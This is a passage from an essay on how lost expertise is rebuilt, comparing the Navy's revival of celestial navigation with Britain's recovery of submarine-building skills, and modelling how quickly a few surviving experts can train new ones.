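The two recoveries differ partly in how much of the skill was tacit knowledge, which people use in their work but have not written down. Every step of celestial navigation is in textbooks and tables, and the sextant has barely changed since the eighteenth century. A learner still needs practice to take an accurate sighting from a moving deck, but she can practise on any clear day, and GPS, which made the skill seem unnecessary, lets her check each result within seconds.

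Barrow's tradesmen had worked from drawings with little detail and relied on experience to fill in the rest. When they left, the yard lost much of that knowledge. A new worker could not easily practise alone, since a yard launches a submarine only every few years and a mistake may not show up until testing. The new drawings were much more detailed, which should make the knowledge easier to keep, but at first they confused the remaining workers, who were used to deciding for themselves.

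Written records help only if people read them. The U.S. Naval Institute's *How to Build a Better Submarine* (2012) advises builders to "document, learn, remember, and use past lessons" between projects. RAND found that people on the Astute project had forgotten or ignored some of the lessons they had learned. Several interviewees said the yard was not applying lessons from the first boat to the later ones.

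Urgency had mixed effects. Because its satellites still worked, the Navy could restore celestial navigation lessons slowly and cheaply, but it had little reason to teach most officers more than the basics. Britain's old submarines were nearing retirement, which justified spending billions on new ones and bringing in foreign experts. But the same pressure led the yard to start building before the design was ready.

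### If nobody had kept the skill

Both recoveries drew on people who had stayed in practice. The Navy could probably have managed without outsiders, but Britain would have struggled. These people only had to be available to teach once somebody else had decided to return to the old way, whereas the holdouts in Lambiotte's model had to persuade others that it was better.

BAE Systems warned the Defence Committee that after a second gap the loss of skill would probably be "irreversible", and the minister for defence procurement said it was unrealistic to expect to rebuild the industry after a ten-year pause. BAE had an obvious interest in regular orders, and its claim is too strong if taken literally, because the Americans launched the first nuclear submarine in the 1950s with nobody to teach them. But they had a large programme and plenty of money, and Britain took a shortcut by putting an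 American reactor in its first nuclear submarine. A country with no teachers would have to repeat much of the original development, though it could study old drawings and existing submarines.

Even a few surviving experts can be enough to rebuild a field. Suppose a profession needs 1,000 experts, and each expert can train three others in five years alongside her normal work. Ignoring retirement, the number of experts would quadruple every five years, so a profession with 100 experts left would reach 1,000 in about 8 years, one with 10 in about 17, and one with a single expert in about 25. Each loss of nine tenths of the remaining experts adds about eight years to the recovery, but once the last one is gone, nobody can train new experts, and people have to work from written records or start again.

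Recovery would also be slower if many institutions needed the same teachers at once. Electric Boat could spare about 100 people for one British yard, but would have had trouble doing the same for ten. Such a shortage is more likely when many institutions lose a skill for the same reason. American designers kept working after a British budget decision, but GPS became available to every navy and maritime academy at about the same time. The Coast Guard Academy ended its full course in celestial navigation within about a year of the Navy's decision in 2006. Delegation to a widely available AI system would be more like the spread of GPS, since every employer could adopt it at once.

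The groups that kept their skills in these cases had reasons to stay in practice. The US government kept ordering submarines from Electric Boat, and international rules still require merchant officers to show some knowledge of celestial navigation to qualify. Keeping in touch with experts was not enough. A private US foundation tried to maintain contact with people who had taught celestial navigation, in case the country had to switch off GPS, but it disbanded in 2002. "The old celestial navigators all passed away," Carraway, who was 88, told the Los Angeles Times.
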